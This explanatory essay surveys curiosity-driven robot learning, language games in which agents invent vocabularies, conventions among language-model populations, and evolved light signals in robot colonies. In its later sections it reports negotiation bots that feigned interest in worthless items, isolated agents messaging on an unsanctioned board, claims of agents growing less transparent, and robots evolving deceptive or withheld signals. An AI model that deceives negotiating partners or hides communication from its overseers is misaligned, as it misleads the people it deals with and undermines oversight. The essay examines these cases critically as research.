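Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high, given how many sequences are possible, and a rough calculation supports them. If the five kinds of peak each occurred once, in random order, looking would come first in one run in five. Biting the wrong way would come before biting the right way in half of those runs, and likewise for bashing. The complete sequence would therefore appear in 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 5%, of runs. The observed 34% is far higher, although the comparison is only approximate because real runs had repeated and missing peaks.

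However, the step from "wrong" to "right" biting is largely a result of how the program forms categories. Any period of biting counts as "wrong" unless the robot is concentrating on the right toy at the same time. IAC begins with one big region and makes finer distinctions only as examples accumulate, so it will usually separate biting from other movements before it separates biting one toy from biting the air.

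This order is still only a tendency. In one of the unusual runs that Oudeyer and colleagues show, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, although it still got each action wrong before getting it right. In another, it was successfully bashing the hanging toy very early, before it had concentrated on anything else. An observer who had seen the first 199 runs could have safely predicted a period of successful biting in the last one, but would have had only about a one in three chance of predicting the complete sequence.

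### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers could build the model because they had arranged for the toys to return to their original state before each new action. The sensor readings therefore depended only on the robot's latest action.

In most rooms, a robot that pushes a ball under a sofa at noon can't practise with it in the afternoon, so one accident can change what it learns later. The Playground Experiment excluded this kind of historical contingency, which arises from changes in the surroundings. Earlier events had lasting effects only in the robot's program, in its stored examples and regions. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this set-up to make learning fast enough for repeated experiments and to avoid the problem of rewards that arrive long after the action. For the same reason, the program looked only one step ahead.

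The 200 runs probably understate how much robots would differ in an ordinary room, because they all used one model of one mat. A statistical model of this kind tends to smooth over rare events, such as somebody walking past and setting off the swing sensor, and it cannot include anything that never happened in the recordings. Even if a tag could come off a real toy after three days, none of the simulated robots would have encountered an untagged toy. The differences between the runs came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the program's random choices.

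Even with the same surroundings, the same body and no outside accidents, the program's random choices were enough to produce different orders of development. But the percentages apply to the model, and 34% of physical AIBOs wouldn't necessarily go through the complete sequence. Checking this would take dozens of day-long runs.

### Stages as attractors

Each run contains thousands of random choices, yet the runs still resemble each other to some degree. Oudeyer and Smith explain this using attractors, an idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state or path that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its domain of attraction.

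They apply the idea to developmental trajectories, the orders in which robots take up and master activities. The usual order is an attractor with a large domain, and other orders are attractors with smaller domains. Each attractor's strength depends on how much learning progress it offers. Random events and small physical differences can send a robot into a different domain, which would explain why some runs depart from the usual order.

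IAC's rules suggest how this could happen. Suppose a few random actions hit the hanging toy early in a run. The program's predictions about bashing improve, so it picks bashing more often. The extra practice produces more examples, the region splits, and one of the new regions contains mostly hits. That region may offer more progress than anything else the robot has tried. A few chance hits could therefore lead to a period of concentrated bashing, perhaps like the one in the unusual run with early success.

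But the advantage ends once the robot can predict the results of bashing, because progress there falls to zero and the program turns to activities it has neglected. Early accidents therefore change the order of activities more than the final set of skills. This fits the 200 runs, in which every robot had a period of successful biting but only a third followed the complete sequence.

So far, the attractor account mostly redescribes these results, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could cover one toy for part of a run and see whether the robot later returned to the usual sequence. They could also fix the angle of the bash, so that bashing involved three numbers, as biting does. If learning progress determines the order, biting should then come first less often.

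### The robot that vocalised to another robot

Oudeyer and Kaplan used a larger version of the experiment to ask why children learn to communicate. Children may have an innate drive for social contact, or they may learn to talk because it gets them food or comfort. Oudeyer and Kaplan explored a third possibility, that general curiosity is enough. They added two motor settings for the pitch and length of a sound and two sensors for the pitch and length of any sound the robot heard. The robot nearby, another AIBO that they call the "adult", repeated the learner's sounds at a lower pitch.

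In the run described, the robot started with random movements. It then tried one type of movement at a time, starting with biting in all directions, followed by looking around, vocalising, biting again and bashing. (Looking came first in the run described in the 2007 paper.) During this stage it sometimes vocalised at the toy elephant or tried to bite the adult robot, which was out of reach. Next it concentrated on biting and bashing the toys suited to each action. Finally, it concentrated on vocalising towards the adult and listening to the adult's imitations.

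Oudeyer and Kaplan attribute the order to difficulty. Biting and bashing affect sensors that give a yes or a no, whereas the pitch and length of a reply vary continuously and so take longer to predict. When Oudeyer and Kaplan repeated the experiment several times, most runs moved from the wrong uses of movements to the right ones and then to vocal exchange, though the number of stages varied a little and intermediate stages sometimes swapped places. They give no percentages.

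The robot discovered that if it looked in a certain direction and made a sound, a related sound would come back. Nobody had programmed that connection into it, or any preference for sounds over toys. The program treated the sound settings as two more unlabelled numbers and the adult as one more object.

However, the designers had built in the connection that the robot found. Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that they designed the robot's body and surroundings to make communication special for a robot with this drive. They also concede that the robot effectively had a dedicated channel for communication, since its sounds did nothing except trigger replies. They respond that the robot had no information about this and had to learn it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the robot had a built-in social drive, but a weaker one to the claim that the outcome was foreseeable. The adult's replies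 were learnable but harder to predict than the toys, so a designer who understood IAC would expect the robot to reach them last.

It is also doubtful that the robot discovered communication. Oudeyer and Kaplan call the exchange a primitive, non-linguistic form of vocal interaction. The sounds had no meaning, and the adult learned nothing from the learner, whereas robots that invent a shared vocabulary have to adjust to each other. A box that recorded sounds and played them back at a lower pitch would have given the learner the same readings, provided it responded under the same conditions. If the adult had replied with random pitches, IAC should have steered the learner away from it, as it would from television static. The learner would eventually turn away from the imitating adult too, once it could predict the replies.

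The experiment shows that a robot can come to spend its time on vocal exchange without any drive specific to communication. This undermines the argument that such behaviour in an infant must reflect a special social motive. The experiment doesn't show that infants lack such a motive, and Oudeyer and Kaplan present the robot as a metaphor to think with rather than a model of child development.

### Ten robots that learned to follow commands

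Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani studied curiosity in robots that also had assigned tasks, in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. Their simulated robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, a 16-by-16-pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. In each trial it receives a command such as "push red cone" and has 30 steps to carry it out. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes give 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

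The robot earns a reward for carrying out the command, so unlike the AIBO, it does not choose its own goals. It is also rewarded for varied movement and for curiosity. The robot's program estimates the hidden state of its situation as a probability distribution and revises the estimate after each observation. The curiosity reward favors actions whose results change this estimate a lot, rather than learning progress. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the revised estimate and the earlier one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

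After 60,000 rounds of training, the ten robots' average success on unpractised commands was 85.1% with the full curiosity reward and 41% without any. Without curiosity, the robots reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity made learning roughly twice as fast. A smaller vocabulary also greatly reduced success. With only 48 possible commands, a third of them used for practice as before, the robots averaged 29% on the rest.

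In another experiment, robots with the same program differed widely in what they learned. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole to earn its reward, and a robot told to go near the green pole had to watch the magenta pillar. All the other commands kept their usual meanings. After 60,000 rounds, average success on the two swapped commands was 51%, but individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%.

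These robots differed less in how they developed than in their final scores. In nine of the ten, success on the exceptions rose, fell and then rose higher than before, in a U-shaped curve. Children show a similar pattern when they say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again. In the comparison group, which had no exceptions to learn, success on the same two commands rose steadily in all ten robots. The researchers also examined how one robot represented the commands internally. Halfway through training, it grouped each exception with the other commands that used the same verb, as if the usual rule applied. By the end, each exception was close to the group whose action it required.

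Nine of the ten robots showed the U-shape, which suggests a statistical regularity, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Those nine robots did not necessarily master the exceptions, since success can dip and recover but still end low.

The U-shape was one of the paper's five hypotheses. Another was that the robots would learn simple actions before complex ones, as the AIBO usually did. The results only partly supported this. The robots were slower to learn to push things left and right, but there was no clear difference in how quickly they learned to watch an object, go near it, push it forward and touch its top. The researchers suggest that the surroundings, the rewards or how easily the robot can perceive an object may also matter. Counting the parameters of a movement roughly predicted the order of learning on the play mat, but ranking actions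 by apparent complexity would have predicted only part of the order here.

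## Robots that invent a shared vocabulary

In some experiments, robots start without any words and have to agree on some. The ten robots that learned to follow commands instead got their vocabulary from the researchers, and the AIBO that vocalised to an imitating partner never had one. The usual method for agreeing on words is the language game, a scripted exchange in which one agent names something, another interprets the name, and both adjust their vocabularies.

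Luc Steels, who led artificial intelligence laboratories in Brussels and Paris, demonstrated this method publicly in the Talking Heads experiment, which opened in Antwerp in June 1999. The robots were steerable cameras facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The agents were programs, each with its own memory, that moved into the cameras to play. Steels (2015) recalls in *The Talking Heads experiment* that he wanted to know whether earlier results would hold for large populations in open-ended surroundings, and how people would interact with the agents.

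### The guessing game

*Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes the game the agents played. The board might show, for example, a red square, a blue triangle and a green circle.

1. Two agents occupy two cameras that face the board. Each divides its own image into objects and measures their colour, brightness, position, size and so on.
2. One agent, the speaker, chooses an object as the topic, for example the red square.
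3. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in the scene, such as "high redness". If it has no such category, it makes one by dividing a range of measurements, for instance splitting horizontal position into left and right.
4. The speaker transmits the word with the highest score for that category. If it has no word for it, it makes up a random string.
5. The other agent, the hearer, looks up the word, picks the object that fits best and points to it by turning its camera.
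6. If the hearer picks the wrong object or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then guesses what the word could have meant in this scene and stores the guess.
7. If the game succeeded, both agents raise the score of the link between word and meaning that they used, and lower the scores of its competitors. If it failed, they lower the score of the link they used.

The feedback shows the hearer which object the speaker meant, but not what the word means. A hearer that learns a new word for a red square on the left could store it as "red", "square" or "left", and two agents may use a word successfully for some time while linking it to different categories. This happened with the word "bozopite", which some agents linked to a large area and others to a large width. Wide objects usually have a large area too, so the difference rarely mattered until the agents met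 tall, narrow objects. One meaning became dominant after a long competition, which is graphed over 250,000 games.

Two rules made the guessing easier. Agents preferred the category on which the topic stood out most, so if three objects had very different colours, they chose colour over position. If two categories were equally striking, they preferred the one with the better established word.

When several words compete for the same meaning, a word that happens to succeed a few times gets a higher score. Agents then use it more often, so other agents learn it, and it becomes more likely to succeed again. For one meaning, "wogglesplat" beat all its rivals over 90,000 games. The scoring rule explains why some word won, but not why that word was "wogglesplat".

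### Four hundred thousand games

The first run lasted from 27 June to 3 October 1999. Agents travelled over the internet between cameras in cities such as Paris, Brussels and Tokyo, and could play together only when they were at the same site. They played 400,000 games. The population rose to just under 2,000, so agents in the final population would have played about 400 games each on average.

A shared vocabulary emerged within days. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts over the run, but regularly used only about 100 words, for concepts like up, down, left, right, green, red, large and small. Steels and colleagues attribute this to the conditions of the game, in which two cameras see the board from different angles. A category that depends on a subtle difference in brightness may work for one agent and fail for the other, while position and strong colours are less affected by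 the change of angle. Someone who knew the cameras and the board could therefore have guessed many of the common meanings, though not the words for them.

Members of the public launched close to 6,000 agents through a website, sent them from site to site and could teach them words. Steels and colleagues don't report how many of the taught words spread. Visitors influenced the vocabulary most clearly through how many agents they launched and where they sent them. Agents that stayed at one site developed words that agents elsewhere did not use. At the start of the second run, in January 2000, people launched so many new agents that a common vocabulary could not form until later.

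Cameras were also sometimes knocked out of position, so they pointed at the wrong objects, and the false feedback destroyed the existing vocabulary. Steels and colleagues studied false feedback in a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings. No shared vocabulary formed when pointing was very unreliable. But when they made pointing accurate until a vocabulary had formed and then restored the original unreliability, communication remained highly successful because the agents could rely on words they already shared. The real agents may have fared worse because their vocabulary was newer or the errors were larger, but the museum experiment had no control group to settle this.

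Another simulation replaced agents as the game went on. Twenty agents kept their shared vocabulary when one of them was replaced every 100 games, but it collapsed when one was replaced every 10 games. The shorter time each agent has to learn helps explain the collapse. At the faster rate, an agent lasts 200 games on average and plays in a tenth of them, or 20. If there are again 10 meanings, it gets about two games to learn each word before it is replaced, compared with about 20 at the slower rate.

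With these simulations, an engineer who knows the turnover and the quality of the feedback can estimate fairly well whether the agents will come to understand each other, without knowing what they will say.

### Humanoids and Lego vehicles

Steels later moved the games to robots with bodies, including Sony's humanoid QRIO and Myon, built by Manfred Hild's team. In *The Robot in the Mirror* (2008), Steels and Michael Spranger had robots invent names for postures. Each robot first moved in front of a mirror to learn how its movements looked from outside. A speaker then named a posture, the hearer adopted the posture it associated with that name, and the speaker checked whether it matched the intended one.

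Robots whose memories are erased develop a different vocabulary when they start again. This is almost inevitable because so many words are possible. If a program builds three-syllable words from a set of 75 syllables, it can make 75³, or 421,875, words, so the chance that two runs settle on the same word for a given posture is one in 421,875. The new vocabularies show that the words depend on chance, but comparing the meanings across restarts would be more informative. The robots have the same joints and see the same postures each time, so they may well form similar categories even if all their words differ.

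Paul Vogt used robots with much simpler bodies, small Lego vehicles that turned on the spot to scan light sources at different heights and then played language games about them. They formed categories around typical examples, or prototypes, instead of repeatedly splitting a range in two. Steels and colleagues acknowledge that Vogt's robots could reach a shared vocabulary, but consider such systems less effective than their own because prototypes differ more from one agent to another.

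### The minimal naming game

Camera errors, ambiguous meanings and newcomers make it hard to see why real robots reach agreement at all. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues studied agreement without these complications in *Sharp Transition Towards Shared Vocabularies in Multi-Agent Systems* (2006). *Lexical Consensus* (2026), a paper on word learning, cites their work as showing that a population can converge on a vocabulary without central control.

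In the minimal game there is only one object to name, and each of the N agents has a list of words for it, which is empty at the start. Each game has these rules:

- Chance picks a speaker and a hearer.
- The speaker says a random word from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a word.
- If the hearer doesn't have the word, it adds it to its list.
- If the hearer does have the word, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.

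There are no scores, and agents don't remember who said what. Here is a possible run with four agents, A to D. The last column gives the chance that "tesu" will eventually win, calculated from the rules.

| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | What happens | Lists afterwards | Chance for "tesu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | bolima | A invents it, B adds it | A, B: bolima. C, D: empty | not yet invented |
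| 2 | C → D | tesu | C invents it, D adds it | A, B: bolima. C, D: tesu | 50% |
| 3 | B → C | bolima | C adds it | A, B: bolima. C: both. D: tesu | 31% |
| 4 | D → A | tesu | A adds it | A, C: both. B: bolima. D: tesu | 50% |
| 5 | C → A | tesu | Success, both delete bolima | A, C, D: tesu. B: bolima | 83% |
| 6 | D → B | tesu | B adds it | A, C, D: tesu. B: both | 97% |
| 7 | A → B | tesu | Success, B deletes bolima | All: tesu | 100% |

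Game 5 largely determined which word won. C knew both words and chose one at random. If it had said "bolima", the odds would have been reversed, giving "bolima" an 83% chance of winning.

Agreement is certain in the long run. An agent's list is never empty after its first game, so once everyone has played, nobody invents any more words. From then on, some possible series of games always leads to agreement. For example, one agent can say the same word to each of the others twice. Anyone who lacks the word adds it the first time, and the second time both agents delete everything else. This takes at most 2(N − 1) games, or six for four agents. Once all the agents have the same single word, their lists no longer change. Such a series is unlikely, but because there are finitely many possible sets of lists, its probability never falls below some fixed positive number. As the agents keep playing,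 the probability that they still haven't agreed therefore shrinks to zero.

The average number of invented words is also predictable. An agent invents a word only if it is the speaker in its first game. The chance of that is one half, so N agents invent N/2 words on average.

A rough calculation shows how the time to agreement grows. Suppose each agent has k words on its list, out of N/2 in circulation. The hearer then knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A failed game adds one word to the lists, whereas a success removes about 2k. While failures are still common, the lists stop growing when the two effects balance:

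(2k/N) · 2k ≈ 1, so k ≈ √N / 2

At that point the agents' lists hold about N^1.5 / 2 words in total. Each game adds at most one word to the hearer's list and one invented word to the speaker's, so reaching that total takes a number of games proportional to N^1.5. In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, the number of games needed to reach agreement grew at about the same rate. A hundred times as many agents therefore need about a thousand times as many games, or ten times as many per agent.

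Before the first game, each of the M possible words has the same chance of winning, 1/M, because the rules depend only on whether two words are the same, not on how they sound. Swapping "tesu" and "bolima" throughout any run in which "tesu" wins gives an equally probable run in which "bolima" wins. By the same argument, each of the N agents has a 1/N chance of inventing the winning word.

Someone who knows the rules can be certain that the robots will agree on a word and can estimate when, but can only guess which word, however long they study the program. But after game 5, an observer who could read the lists would bet on "tesu". An observer who knew the random seed could calculate the winning word before the first game.

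The proof that agents will agree depends on the game being simple. The Talking Heads never had identical vocabularies, and new agents and camera errors kept disturbing them. Steels and colleagues found that the agents could communicate well anyway, since an agent can understand a word that it would not choose itself. Agreement also depends on which agents meet. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that in large groups it may be unrealistic for everyone to meet everyone, and that the naming game eliminates competing languages gradually. When Steels and Angus McIntyre increased contact between simulated groups that had been separate, the language of the largest group tended to win, so an observer could use the groups' sizes to predict the outcome.

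### What the designers supplied

A fair objection is that Steels's robots invented very little. The designers scripted the game, including who speaks, who points and when. They supplied the means of making up words, had each agent recognise the others' words perfectly and gave the agents rules for changing their scores. Only the pairing of words and meanings was new. The possible meanings were also limited in advance, since an agent could only divide up measurements that its designers had chosen. With ten kinds of measurement and three successive splits of each, there are 10 × (2 + 4 + 8), or 140, simple categories, all of which an engineer could have listed.

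Steels and colleagues concede much of this. They say they explicitly programmed the scripts for cooperation and that nobody, as far as they know, had explained how such scripts could arise by themselves. They reply that they were looking for the ingredients a vocabulary needs, and that the ones they supplied could have evolved for purposes other than language. A memory that links two things in both directions, for example, would also help an animal remember where it found food. They also stress that the agents had no ready-made concepts, no access to each other's meanings, no understanding of each other's minds and no central program to impose a common vocabulary.

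The objection is right that the robots did not invent communication. They had to play the game and produce a random string whenever they lacked a word, so new words were bound to appear. Nobody taught them the vocabulary, but saying "Nobody taught them a language" misleadingly suggests that they also invented everything around it. Steels's reply shows that local games are enough for a whole population to reach agreement, which the objection doesn't address. Simulations that removed one condition at a time support this. Without reliable pointing or a stable population, the agents followed the same script but developed no shared vocabulary.

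Some later experiments supply more than Steels did, and others less. In *Lexical Consensus*, the researchers introduce the words, and the agents only have to connect them with what they perceive. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) lets language-model agents choose their own words, but only three-syllable strings from a fixed set of sounds. Its agents name computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artifacts, for which the models should have no suitable word from their training. In both cases, the part the designers fixed is predictable from the code, so any surprises would have to come from the rest.

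### The "language" of October 2026

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that AI had created a language of its own. The Polish technology site Spider's Web ran the headline *AI stworzyła własny język, choć nikt jej nie kazał. To przerażające* (2026), or "AI created its own language, though nobody told it to. This is terrifying." The study behind these reports came from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Steels had founded the artificial intelligence laboratory, and the University of Namur. Its agents were small programs built for language games and unrelated to chatbots. In the standard version, ten agents played a million games and then 100,000 more as a test. On some of the 37 data sets, more than 99% of their exchanges succeeded.

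Researchers at the same two universities had already described such a method two years earlier. In the game presented by Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, ten agents refer to objects in scenes of three to ten. The objects may be shapes in an image, but also wines or credit card transactions, each described by a series of measurements. A word's meaning consists of a typical value, a spread and a weight for each measurement. The agent calculates how well an object with measurements x fits the word as

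similarity = Σ wᵢ · exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

where μᵢ is the typical value for measurement i, σᵢ is the spread and wᵢ is the weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The speaker then works out how much better the word fits the topic than the closest other object, and multiplies this margin by the word's score, which reflects its past success.

Suppose a word concerns only alcohol, with a typical value of 0.7 and a spread of 0.1. A wine at 0.7 has a similarity of 1 and a wine at 0.8 has a similarity of 0.37, so the margin is 0.63. Multiplying this by the starting score of 0.5 gives the word a rating of 0.32. An older word with a margin of only 0.40 but a score of 0.9 has a rating of 0.36, so the speaker will use it even though the new word separates the wines better. An agent's choice of word therefore depends on its history as well as on the wines.

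If no word singles out the topic, the program has the speaker invent one, so the headline's claim that nobody told the agents to do this is false. But nobody chose the words, and no central program imposed them. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also report that the method works when agents have defective or differently calibrated sensors, which would be useful for real robots.

People can trace each word back to the sensor data behind it, as 张 (2026) explains in *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily. For the wine word above, someone reading the agent's memory would see a high weight on alcohol and know what the word was about.

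That is harder with neural networks, whose meanings are spread over many numbers. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of networks on a similar game with colours, photographs of everyday scenes and celebrity faces. The agents give meanings to a fixed set of symbols rather than making up new strings. After a success, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same symbol again. The hearer learns from every game which object the symbol referred to and learns to imitate the speaker's choice. The researchers measure agreement as the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene.

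Toquebiau and colleagues found that languages are easier to learn when their speakers agree more. This gives an established vocabulary a further advantage, since newcomers learn it faster than a divided one. The finding also fits the Talking Heads experiment, where the vocabulary, once established, persisted as new agents kept joining.

### Conventions among language models

Large language models already know words before they play such games. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested how this affects the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired agents from populations of 24 to 200 and asked each agent to choose a name, such as a letter, from a common list. The two agents got a reward if their choices matched; otherwise, they got a penalty and saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own recent games, and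 its instructions did not mention a wider population.

The populations settled on a common name without central control, as in the minimal game. But some names won more often than others across runs, even when individual agents had shown no preference among them. The symmetry argument doesn't apply because a language model may treat the letter A differently from the letter M.

Unbiased agents can form a biased population. An agent without any memories may pick two letters equally often but respond to a failed game in a way that slightly favours one of them. Repetition then magnifies the difference. As an illustration, if two letters compete until one is ten steps ahead, and each step goes to A with a probability of 55%, A will win about 88% of the time. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss the bias. Repeated runs of the whole population reveal it, and an observer who has seen them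 can predict the next winner better than chance.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used an alternative name. When these agents made up a large enough minority of the group, they could overturn an established convention. The name in use at the end of a run therefore depended on which agents took part as well as on the models' biases.

It is less clear whether people could join such a convention. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that LLMs form conventions with other LLMs, and people with other people, but that LLMs and people do not form them with each other.

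### Facebook's negotiating bots

*Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues* (2017), by Mike Lewis and colleagues, describes two agents that negotiated in English over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each attached its own values to the items and could not see the other's. The research was less dramatic than a much-repeated story about it from 2017, in which Facebook's engineers shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

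The researchers first trained a model to imitate negotiations between people. They then let it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it obtained. When both copies learned from these rewards, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore let only one copy learn and kept the other fixed, as a partner that still wrote like a person.

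Lewis and colleagues wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training method. The drift away from English is easy to explain in hindsight. The bots earned points for books, hats and balls, and a bot that wrote poor English lost nothing as long as its partner responded well. The researchers did not claim that the odd messages were a new language. To support that claim, someone would have to show that particular phrases had stable meanings, for example by changing one phrase and checking whether the partner's offer changed with it.

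The paper contains a better example of behaviour that nobody programmed. Some of the trained bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

According to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), the American company Emergence AI placed agents in eight virtual worlds and found that some of the agents developed their own vocabulary and exchanged messages that people could not understand. The study has not been peer reviewed. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

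Satya Nitta, the head of Emergence AI, sees clear evidence that the company's agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. Unreadable messages alone are weak evidence of that, since Facebook's bots also became hard to read when their reward stopped depending on good English. Seven of Emergence AI's eight worlds also ran on a single model each, so if those models were all different, each had only one such run. A strange vocabulary in one world could then reflect a stable tendency of the model or an accident that would not happen again. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (September 2026) introduced GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents. Researchers could use such a platform to restart the same population many times and count how often its messages become unreadable.

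## Signals that evolve in repeated populations of robots

The robots that agreed on words followed a script that made them name things, but evolutionary roboticists use no such script. They give each simulated robot a lamp and a camera, score it on finding food, and see whether the lamp comes to mean anything after many generations of selection. Because the score fixes the task, this is not open-ended learning in the strict sense. But nobody specifies the signals, and researchers can rerun the process many times and count the outcomes, which they can't do with anecdotes about odd evolved solutions.

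### How a population of controllers evolves

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten robots in a square arena, three metres wide, with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light. A robot could distinguish them only at close range, by the colour of a paper disc on the floor. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The controllers evolved like this:

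1. Genome: The program starts with random strings of 240 bits. Every eight bits form a gene, which sets a number between −1 and 1.
2. Neural network: The 30 numbers are the strengths of the connections between ten inputs and three outputs. The inputs register food, poison, and the red and blue light in four directions. The outputs control the left track, the right track and the lamp.
3. Trial: The robots spend a minute in the arena. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gains a point if it is at the food and loses one if it is at the poison. Each colony goes through ten trials.
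4. Selection: The program keeps the genomes of the best 200 of the 1,000 robots in the population.
5. Reproduction: The program pairs these genomes at random, occasionally swaps sections between them, and flips each bit with a probability of 1%. The new genomes then go through steps 2 to 4.

A new genome has 2.4 flipped bits on average, and about one in eleven has none. The researchers continued for 500 generations.

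The population learns, in the sense that its average score rises from one generation to the next, but no single robot learns anything lasting. A robot's connection strengths stay the same throughout its life, and its only memory is a trace of having touched food or poison that halves in about 0.7 seconds. If robots in generation 500 approach blue light, it is because earlier robots that happened to do so scored well and left more copies of their genes.

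Repeatability is easy to study in robots because each replicate begins with new random genomes in an identical arena and inherits nothing from earlier runs. Twenty replicates of 500 generations involve ten million one-minute trials. Running them one after another on real robots would take 19 years, so Floreano and colleagues used a physics simulator. They later loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

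### Lights for food and lights for poison

The food had room for only eight of the ten robots, so a robot that attracted others to it risked losing its own place. Whether selection favours signalling therefore depends on who benefits. Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of ten clones with colonies of ten unrelated robots. They also compared selecting the best individuals with selecting the best colonies, where all the robots from the top 20 colonies became parents. Each of the four combinations had 20 replicates, plus control runs in which the lamps did not work.

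| Colony | Selection | Where robots lit up | Colony score compared with no lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 replicates, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food in all 20 | Lower |

When colonies were made up of clones and selected as a group, robots approached blue light in all 12 populations that lit up near food, and avoided it in seven of the eight that lit up near poison. The signal and the response have to match, because a mutation that reversed only the response in a food-signalling colony would make the robots drive away from food, and one that reversed only the signal would make them drive towards poison. A population can therefore switch between signalling food and signalling poison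 only by going through a stage in which communication fails.

A population can get stuck with the worse signalling system. Food-signalling populations scored 259.6 on average and poison-signalling ones 197.0, yet none of the 20 populations switched during the last 200 generations. The choice of system therefore mattered, unlike in the naming game, where the winning word worked no better than its rivals.

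Populations switched from poison signals to food signals more easily where robots rarely used their signal, because a colony that depended little on a signal lost little when it stopped working. Among clones under individual selection, poison-signalling robots lit up only 18% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% under colony selection. Three of the clone populations under individual selection switched to food signals in the last 200 generations, as did one population of unrelated robots under colony selection, where the figure was 24%.

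The 20 populations show that both systems recur, but 12 out of 20 is too few to establish which is more common, since the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

Floreano and colleagues call the lights of unrelated, individually selected robots deceptive. The robots lit up far from the food, but in 17 of 20 replicates others still approached the light. "Deceptive" refers only to the effect, since a network with 30 connections has no intention to deceive. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots lit up at random in the early generations. Blue light was a useful guide to the food because many robots had gathered there, and robots that approached the light did well. Lighting up elsewhere then became an advantage because it reduced the crowd at the food.

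### Robots that came to withhold information

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation on unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made the robots light up at random half of the time. After generation 2, the area near the food was always brighter than the rest of the arena, and robots soon evolved to approach blue light. Biologists call such an accidental source of information a cue, whereas a signal is a behaviour that selection has shaped to regulate what others can find out.

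To measure the information, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by their blue light. They then calculated the share of time, p₁ to p₄, that the food lay in the quarter with each rank:

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ p_q ln p_q

I is 0 when the light does not indicate where the food is, and 1 when the food always lies in the quarter with the same rank.

In a second experiment, the robots' use of the lamp could evolve. Information rose to 0.12 by generation 16, the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and equally often in each of the other quarters. It then fell sharply until generation 46, as robots that lit up near food attracted competitors and left fewer descendants, but it never fell to zero. As the light became a poorer guide, robots responded to it less, so lighting up at the food put a robot at less of a disadvantage,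 and selection against it weakened.

Over the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, but on average the robots were slightly attracted to it. These figures combine 200,000 robots from all 20 replicates, so the proportions in a single population may have been different.

Mitri and colleagues tested whether constant mutation alone explained the remaining lights by cutting the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth of their former values after generation 250. Robots then lit up a third less often near food, but more of them stayed there, so the amount of information hardly changed.

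### Twenty populations and two strategies

The most detailed evidence on repeatability comes from Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*. They removed the poison and made the food visible only to robots on top of it. The food covered less than 1% of the floor, so help from others was valuable. Each group had 20 clones that could emit green or blue light, and a robot's score was the share of time it spent on the food. Twenty populations evolved separately for 1,000 generations.

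In every population, robots on the food came to emit one colour, on average for 86% of the time. The lamps and sensors work almost identically for green and blue, so the choice of food colour is about as arbitrary as the winning word in the naming game. In 11 populations, robots hardly used the other colour. In the remaining nine, they often emitted it away from the food, and it came to indicate that there was no food nearby.

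| | One signal (11 populations) | Two signals (9 populations) |
|---|---|---|
| Early generations | The food colour on food overtakes the other colour elsewhere within 10 generations | The other colour elsewhere rises faster than the food colour on food |
| Later generations | The other colour elsewhere is close to zero after generation 50 | Both signals stay in use |
| Effect of blocking the food colour on food | Lower scores from generation 20 on | Lower scores |
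| Effect of blocking the other colour elsewhere | None in any generation | Lower scores in every generation after the first |
| Time on food without competition | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| Time on food in competition | 11.1% | 14% |

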